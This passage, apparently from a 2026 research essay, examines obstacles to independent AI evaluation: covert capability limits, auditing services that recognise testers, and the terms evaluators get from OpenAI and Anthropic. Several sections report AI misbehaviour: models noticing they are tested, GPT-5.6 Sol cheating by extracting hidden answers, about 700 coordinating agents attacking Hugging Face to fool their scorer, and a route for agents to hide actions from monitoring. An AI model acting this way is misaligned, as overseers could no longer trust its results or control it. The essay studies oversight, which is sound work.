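Researchers who pay the developer directly avoid these problems, but in June 2026 even they could not be sure of getting the named model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, plus safeguards meant to make it fit for the public. Users could tell when the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry had acted. If a classifier flagged a request, either the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice, or the API refused and the tester could choose to send the request to Opus.

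Anthropic treated one subject differently. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the passage from the 319-page system card on his blog. For requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The card listed three methods:

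- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model.
- *Steering vectors* are numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra or selected weights and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's worry about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic also said that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

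AI researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly. On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limits visible.

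Its explanation, which Willison reproduced, is that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, and that takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and wrongly catch fewer people. This is a real engineering advantage, but it comes entirely from hiding the safeguard from users, including testers.

An outside evaluator who used the API in those first days would have received different things depending on the subject.

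| Subject of the test | What came back | Could the evaluator tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Most subjects | Fable 5's own answer | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, if flagged | A refusal, or an answer from Opus 4.8 | Yes, from the response or the logs |
| Building frontier AI models, if flagged | A deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5 | No |

The 0.03% figure is of little use for judging the last row, because benchmark requests differ from ordinary traffic. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the visible safeguards, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, recorded a switch to Opus on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators on a benchmark of long tasks reported refusals on about 35%. A test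 of whether Fable 5 could build a training pipeline might have consisted almost entirely of requests that the hidden limits were designed to catch.

With the visible safeguards, a tester can report two scores, as Vals AI did for a set of graduate-level science questions. "Fable 5" scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as wrong. Under the hidden limits, a tester would have had only one score, which would have been correct for the public product but too low for the model. That could mislead safety testers as well as customers. How far a model can speed up AI research is one of the questions that safety testers most want to answer, and here an outsider would have reported the model's restricted performance as its full ability.

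If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits on Fable 5 in its *System Card* (2026), outsiders might have taken months to notice them, if they noticed at all. A weak answer normally looks like the work of a weak model, and Fable 5 had no earlier unrestricted public version to compare it with. Testers might still have suspected something, since the *System Card* says that early prototypes of the limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly.

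Anthropic revised the card on 11 June so that flagged requests of this kind also went visibly to Opus 4.8. The model went offline the next day under the government order, so hardly anyone had time to compare the two arrangements.

Visible limits still change a model's score. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on a test of coding tasks and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts passing to Opus 4.8 partway through. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that it scored 54.8% on Mercor's software-engineering benchmark, about ten points lower than in June. Nearly all the loss came from debugging tasks, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on a benchmark of professional work barely moved. Mercor sells neither model, but it owns the benchmarks. If its figures are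 right, papers from June and July could both report accurate scores for "Claude Fable 5" that differ by about ten points.

In September Anthropic again released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), so its strongest results may again come from a configuration that most academics can't use.

Anthropic stored Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, and for up to two years if it flagged a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model because it would have had to hand the questions over.

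### Repeating a study later

A tester who gets the right model may not be able to test it again later. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only a few months, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor criticized. By August 2024, Anyscale, one of the nine companies in Gao and colleagues' audit, had withdrawn the service they tested. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found have closed, and nobody can now check which models the papers that relied on them tested.

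Developers also remove settings. Chen and colleagues turned the randomness of the answers down to 0.1, which makes repeated runs easier to compare, and Gao and colleagues' test asks for a setting of 1. When Zhang and colleagues ran their fingerprinting procedure on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had to delete settings that these models didn't support. They also left each model at its default *reasoning effort*, which governs how much it works through a problem before answering and which the provider can change. Effort matters enough that Anthropic corrected its Fable 5 card in June because it had named the wrong level for one result. OpenAI and Google have also restricted log-probabilities since the 2024 attack that recovered part of a model.

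Testers often cannot see a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning text and showed ChatGPT users a summary. A summary may leave out the step a tester is looking for, such as the point at which a triage tool ruled out a heart attack. A model also writes the summary, and the provider can change how it is written without changing the model being tested. Two researchers could then get identical answers but different summaries of the reasoning behind them.

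Companies have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning text. Lambert, in Interconnects, argues that this text is unusually useful for training a rival model to imitate the original. He thinks companies would have to make their models less intelligent to protect it completely, but he admits this is a guess and complains that they haven't published enough for anyone to do better. Testers can still count the tokens a model used, which is how Zhang and colleagues found some resellers' answers suspiciously uniform in length. Token counts may show that a model reasoned less than usual, but not what it reasoned about.

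Researchers can reduce this problem with ordinary record-keeping. Zhang and colleagues ask them to publish the exact address and version they used, with dates, to keep every raw answer, and to repeat a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests. These steps can't bring back a retired model, but they let a later reader see whether a failed replication tested the same model.

### When the provider recognises the tester

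In the cases so far, the provider changed the model mostly for reasons of cost and safety. A provider could also change its answers because it knows that someone is checking. It might recognise a university email address, a registered research account, a published benchmark question or a burst of 960 similar medical prompts. Harrington and Vermeulen advise using the ordinary commercial route instead of a special research version, but this removes only some of these clues.

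*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) shows how little a single answer can prove. Its example is a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason, such as wearing the wrong shoes. A person turned away can check that she is wearing those shoes and that she was refused entry, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people with the same shoes.

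The formal version concerns a service that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Each applicant's details *x* consist of a legitimate part, *x*ₗ, and a part that the service must not use, *x*ₐ. The service's real rule, *C*, uses both parts and gives the decision *y* = *C*(*x*ₗ, *x*ₐ). The service can instead explain the decision with an invented rule, *C*′, which uses only *x*ₗ and gives this applicant the same decision. Such a rule always exists. The crudest one gives the decision *y* to anyone with exactly this applicant's legitimate details and the opposite decision to everybody else. A practical service would build a more plausible rule, as Le Merrer and Trédan did with decision trees. The explanation is consistent with the applicant's details and the decision, and it uses only legitimate details. So no single explanation from a remote service can prove that the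 service doesn't discriminate.

Several queries can expose the lie. If two applicants have the same *x*ₗ, different *x*ₐ and opposite decisions, no rule based on *x*ₗ alone can account for both. But Le Merrer and Trédan found, using German credit records and a neural network, that a user searching for such a pair would probably miss it in practice.

An auditor who suspects a specific problem has a much better chance of finding it. If removing an applicant's insurance changes the decision in 5% of cases, an auditor who submits pairs that are identical except for insurance needs 59 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed decision. The Mount Sinai study used this kind of design. Le Merrer and Trédan's pessimism applies best when the auditor doesn't know what to look for or the service answers auditors differently from other users.

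Later theory is less encouraging about that second case. In *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues considered a platform that may alter its model after an audit as long as the model still gives the same answers to the audit questions. They proved that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats choosing them at random when the auditor is estimating, say, the gap in approval rates between two groups. Such a model can give the right answer to every question on the auditor's list and behave differently elsewhere, so the auditor can't use those answers to be certain about the rest. This is relevant to large language models, which are among the most flexible models.

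The Fable 5 episode shows that a company can vary the quality of a model's answers by request. A classifier read each request, and the system quietly weakened some of the replies. Anthropic selected requests by subject and disclosed the practice, which is very different from cheating on an audit. But a company could use the same mechanism to target an account name or a known test question without telling anyone.

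The most practical way to detect whether a service treats researchers differently is to ask it the same questions from two accounts. Gao and colleagues' test can compare two accounts as well as two companies. One account could belong openly to the research group and the other to an ordinary customer. A large *D* would show that the service treats them differently. At their prices the answers would cost a dollar or two. Finding a second account that the company can't link to the first is harder, and opening one may break the company's terms. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool what they observe, which would avoid this problem if enough ordinary customers agreed to send a few questions each.

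This test can't catch a provider that recognises the questions, because both accounts would get the same special treatment. Auditors would need fresh questions that read like ordinary use, and they could use each one only once, since the provider sees every prompt. A difference between the accounts would justify asking the company for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, because the cause could be harmless, such as the company trying out a new version on some of its customers.

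In principle, a provider could use cryptography to commit to a particular model and attach to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Gao and colleagues note that such methods scale too poorly for large language models. In one 2022 study, a single proof took 41 minutes for a much smaller image-recognition model. Secure enclaves are faster because the hardware can certify which model it is running, and Zhang and colleagues mention them as a way to verify services that run open-weight models.

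Both techniques need the provider's cooperation, and the certificate would have to cover everything between the user's question and the answer. Rewriting a prompt or steering a model's activations does not change the stored weights, so a certificate that covered only the weights would have been accurate even while either method was secretly limiting Fable 5's performance.

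## Case reports: evaluators before release and inside the companies

The proofs and certificates that would settle which model a service runs all need the provider's help. A few organisations get that help, and some have published accounts of what a developer let them see. These case reports are good evidence that an access term existed and stopped someone from checking a specific thing, but they can't show how common the term is. Developers have often reviewed the text, evaluators whom a developer turns away seldom write a report, and METR and OpenAI appear in the published cases much more than anyone else.

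### Short tests of nearly finished models

In 2025, outside evaluators usually had a short time to test a nearly finished model before its release. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all did this kind of testing. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time the EU's Code of Practice suggests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers its tests of that model and GPT-5.

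The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. One developer chose "more than three weeks" and another "more than two weeks". The longest option was more than five weeks. Since these were maximums, the usual evaluator presumably had less time. The survey also asked whether evaluators could publish freely after the release, whether they could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, or whether the company published the findings itself. Many of the disputes of 2026 were about these choices.

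Testing by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows why time matters. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used it to learn how the system was built. It then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws but at first thought them useless because other protections stood in the way. With only a week, it might well have reported them as harmless. After more analysis, the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

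In May, Apollo Research (2026) reported that models increasingly note in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all did. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results mean little, and more time alone would not solve this problem. Evaluators look for signs of test recognition mainly by reading the model's raw reasoning, which they see only if the developer chooses to share it. Apollo also expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have noticed.

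When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the model's raw reasoning, a version without guardrails, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

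METR estimated 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. One of its main conclusions was still that the model could not fully automate AI research, and it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

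METR was unusually frank about the terms of its evaluation. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

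METR was also cautiously reassured by OpenAI's monitoring of the models its own staff used, because the monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had disclosed them to METR. But if a later model appeared to misbehave less, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought a traditional test before release could never settle this, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

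### The UK institute and American models

Testers can also lose early access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only, without letting the UK institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this had not happened before with an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access.

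Anthropic did not answer ITPro's request for a reason. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave one in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of MPs. According to Kelly, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office was more relaxed in public, and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

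The next exclusion involved Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released the same day. Kelly cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US authorities had already finished testing that model.

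De Zoete's institute was excluded from Mythos 5.1 along with everyone else outside the US, so nationality explains the exclusion better than retaliation does, even though the institute had recently published an unflattering account of how Mythos 5 behaved in one of its tests. The reason hardly matters to a researcher in Manchester or Berlin. The institute is in daily contact with AI companies and has long-standing arrangements to test their models, and it still had to wait for another country's government to decide.

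### Six days at OpenAI

Pre-release testing also misses models that a company never releases, a gap METR had begun to address before the summer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of release dates. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. The companies shared internal models and non-public information. METR also drew on an exercise in which a red-teamer worked inside a company, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one who spent three weeks at Anthropic.

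In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for clues about how to fool the program that scored them. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved, less than two weeks after METR had reported how often it cheated. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a research prototype that the company never intended to release did most of the damage, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

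OpenAI invited two METR staff members to investigate, along with a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After the researchers questioned how it had compiled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days, then for another two after they pointed out gaps. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

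The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and the researchers took it for a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent using it had usually organised much of the work. If they had spent only two days on site, they would have misread who was coordinating the agents.

Even six days was little time to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers were there throughout, each had about 72 transcripts to cover per day. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong.

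OpenAI set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The evaluators could therefore describe what the agents did, while OpenAI itself explained why its safeguards had failed. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits, equal to 400 of the $1,000 grants that Anthropic offered outside researchers in 2024.

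OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The private report had more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, so METR paraphrased others. The researchers edited the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

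METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. METR stands by its conclusions, but these concerns affected its drafting and redaction decisions, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

### What evaluators learned from private evidence

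From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher in OpenAI's offices testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get round security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

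In June, METR counted OpenAI's internal monitoring as a reassuring sign. By August, METR knew of a serious gap in that monitoring, which it could hardly have found through an API.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions, although they had done so in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency next time.

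An academic who reads only the summary can't check the findings against the code or tell whether OpenAI removed anything. That will matter more as models become more capable, because companies will have to rely more on their monitoring.

### The September pledges

After the details of the Hugging Face attack came out, company leaders made much more ambitious promises. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside it with much of an employee's access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise the same day, describing "employee-like access".

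Six days later evaluators set out their own terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Its letter drew more than 100 signatures at first, many from professors signing in a personal capacity, and had more than 200 by October. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
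- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publicise their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as privacy or security, and evaluators can speak to its board without a filter.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding.
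- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to data about customers and other third parties. This includes frank private conversations with staff.

The AI Evaluator Forum points to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, as a way to turn such conditions into rules. It cites early use by METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

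Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members share staff, board members and donors with one another and with the industry they assess. He cites Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently left an AI company or have a job offer from one. AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and has no remedy for an evaluator's fear of losing future access.

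These arguments concern incentives, and Bak-Coleman's examples don't show that anyone changed a finding. People who know how to test the strongest models have often worked for the companies that build them, so a strict rule on past employment would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. The point about future access is harder to dismiss, because METR concedes much of it in its footnote on the Hugging Face report.

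### Accenture as evaluator and customer

On the day the letter came out, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch models in training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards yet existed.

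Accenture would struggle to meet the letter's first condition. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a partnership had made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers. The companies also have a joint business group, which Anthropic describes as having its own staff and sales strategy. A bad report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps sell. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, which a small nonprofit might not, but that is weak protection while its consultants are recommending Claude to clients.

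Anthropic is also paying for the work directly, citing the "importance and urgency of this work", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR relies on donations, though it accepts free access and tokens from the companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

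### Control over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. In October Reuters reported that both companies had privately been asking for significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened with some evaluators by 8 October.

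Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions.

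Under OpenAI's approach, readers at least learn that something is missing. Anthropic's rule for new firms lets the company hold up a whole report, and it applies to the evaluators the public knows least about. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar firms from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are common in the technology industry, but the information a laboratory most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, may be just what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

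The companies fear that embedded staff will carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring anyone from being embedded at one laboratory while working at another. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

### OpenAI's November agreements

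On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a narrow task, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which makes tools for reading models' internals, will help to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers.

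In a text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI says it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the evaluation. Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

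Apollo published its redaction terms, which are more precise than those in the earlier cases. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

The terms on interviews are tighter. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

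If an engineer on the approved list mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks during training, Apollo could publish this only if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation and that this limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn about the gap. An engineer who wasn't on the list would have to raise the matter knowing that OpenAI would hear of the conversation.

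Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Nobody had access to Slack, where staff message one another. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she likened the situation to being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

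Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI, in a footnote, described METR's scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz objected in thezvi that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but welcomed the agreements as a start.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Boise State Public Radio, it also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, since nobody had run such a programme before, and four months with unreleased models and training data is far more than outsiders had in 2025. But Altman used the words "employee-like access", and OpenAI could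 have let assessors read Slack without a standard.

The critics included three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were haggling over small improvements in access the week he left, after Altman had promised far more.

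Public accounts don't show whether the dismissals were justified, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. Either way, staff could become more careful around evaluators, since they know that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would not have helped those three, because it asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but doesn't ask the same for employees who talk to them.

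### The terms compared

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who, and for how long | What they could see | Money and computing | Control over the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol before release | METR | The model through an API, with its raw reasoning | No fee | OpenAI had to approve it |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | METR and Redwood, one researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some staff, under escort | No fee to METR | Public summary only; the evaluators could not disclose redactions |
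| Hugging Face incident | Two from METR and one from Redwood, six days | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | No fee; about $400,000 in API credits | OpenAI could redact; a statement covers important redactions |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Faculty, with investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's", details unsettled | Anthropic pays | Anthropic may approve the reports of firms new to it |
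| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI may redact evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | No public results on internal-only models |

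In its three cases, METR could publish less when it had deeper access. It could describe its API tests of GPT-5.6 Sol at length, but after three weeks with OpenAI's internal code it could release only a summary. Companies will probably keep asking for this trade-off, because an evaluator with deeper access could leak more. Apollo's terms are the best attempt so far to ease it, since readers will know roughly how much of the evidence is missing.

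### Universities

None of the evaluators in the table is a university, and neither company's announcement named one. Academics did comment on the terms, and signatories of the Forum's letter include Stephen Casper, now at Harvard, who led the 2024 paper arguing that black-box access is not enough, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who disputed the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse. They signed as individuals, and their research still depends on the API and open-weight models.

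Some of the conditions would be very awkward for a university group. The researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring worked on company devices that never left the building. A doctoral student can't easily write a thesis from a private 61-page report, and a professor who studies several companies' models could not accept a ban on working with two laboratories at once. Specialist organisations can accept these conditions because access is a large part of what they offer.

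Having so few evaluators narrows the subjects they cover. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and the Hugging Face attack is a good reason to start there. But none of the four assessors will check whether ChatGPT Health sends people with emergencies to hospital, or how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that it has given outsiders deep access, even though physicians and psychologists have no more access than before.

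It also removes the usual ways of catching an evaluator's mistakes. METR's researchers corrected their misreading of "PHASEONE" because OpenAI invited them back. In most sciences a rival group would reanalyse the data, but nobody else has the complete transcripts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that tests of agents working together add so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Many competing groups usually solve such problems of method better than a handful busy with contracts.

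The companies have a reasonable case for starting small. Each new evaluator could leak information, and few groups can yet handle thousands of long transcripts. But the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members have the most to gain from exclusive access, called embedded evaluation a complement to broader access for independent researchers. Companies could begin with modest steps, such as letting a second team reanalyse the Hugging Face transcripts on OpenAI's premises, under the redaction terms Apollo has already accepted.

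## The theory of signals: what does opening a model to testers say about its developer?

The inference that a developer with something to hide would keep testers out is valid only under certain conditions, and AI testing often fails to meet them. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly in markets for labour and consumer goods, and have used models to work out when it is valid.

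### Acts that cost some people more than others

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants can change some of the things the employer sees, such as their education, and Spence calls these *signals*. Education helps the employer tell applicants apart only if the less productive ones have to spend more money, time or effort to get it. If everyone has to spend the same, all applicants will respond to the wages on offer in the same way, and the employer will learn nothing from a degree.

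In Michael Spence's numerical example, an employer can correctly identify productive workers by their education, even though education makes no one more productive. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the first kind *y* and the second kind *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold *t*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies up to the threshold ends up with 2 − *t*, so she won't study if *t* is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *t*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *t* is less than 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, only the productive workers study, so the employer's belief about them is correct. With a threshold of 0.8, everyone studies, so a degree doesn't show which workers are more productive.

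Admitting testers takes about the same staff time and carries about the same risk of leaks for careful and careless developers. But a careless developer risks more damage from the findings, because it has more flaws to find. This damage occurs only if the testers can look deeply enough to find the flaws and are free to publish them. Admitting testers is therefore much weaker evidence of care when the developer can veto their report.

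Employers in Spence's model also correct their beliefs by hiring many people and seeing how they perform. Only a few companies build the strongest AI models, and outsiders rarely learn how careful one of them was unless something goes wrong. A mistaken belief about what access means could therefore last for years. But AI developers release models every few months, so they can build a reputation for honest signalling, which Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to do.

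Signals can also lose their value. Job applicants used to show their ability partly through well-written applications, but language models have made these easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates a labour market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Employers in the simulation hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Similarly, if any AI company can easily announce an outside evaluator, careful companies lose a way to stand out.

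### What to make of silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what buyers should conclude when a seller says little or nothing. Suppose a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six apples in a box, buyers should assume exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors.

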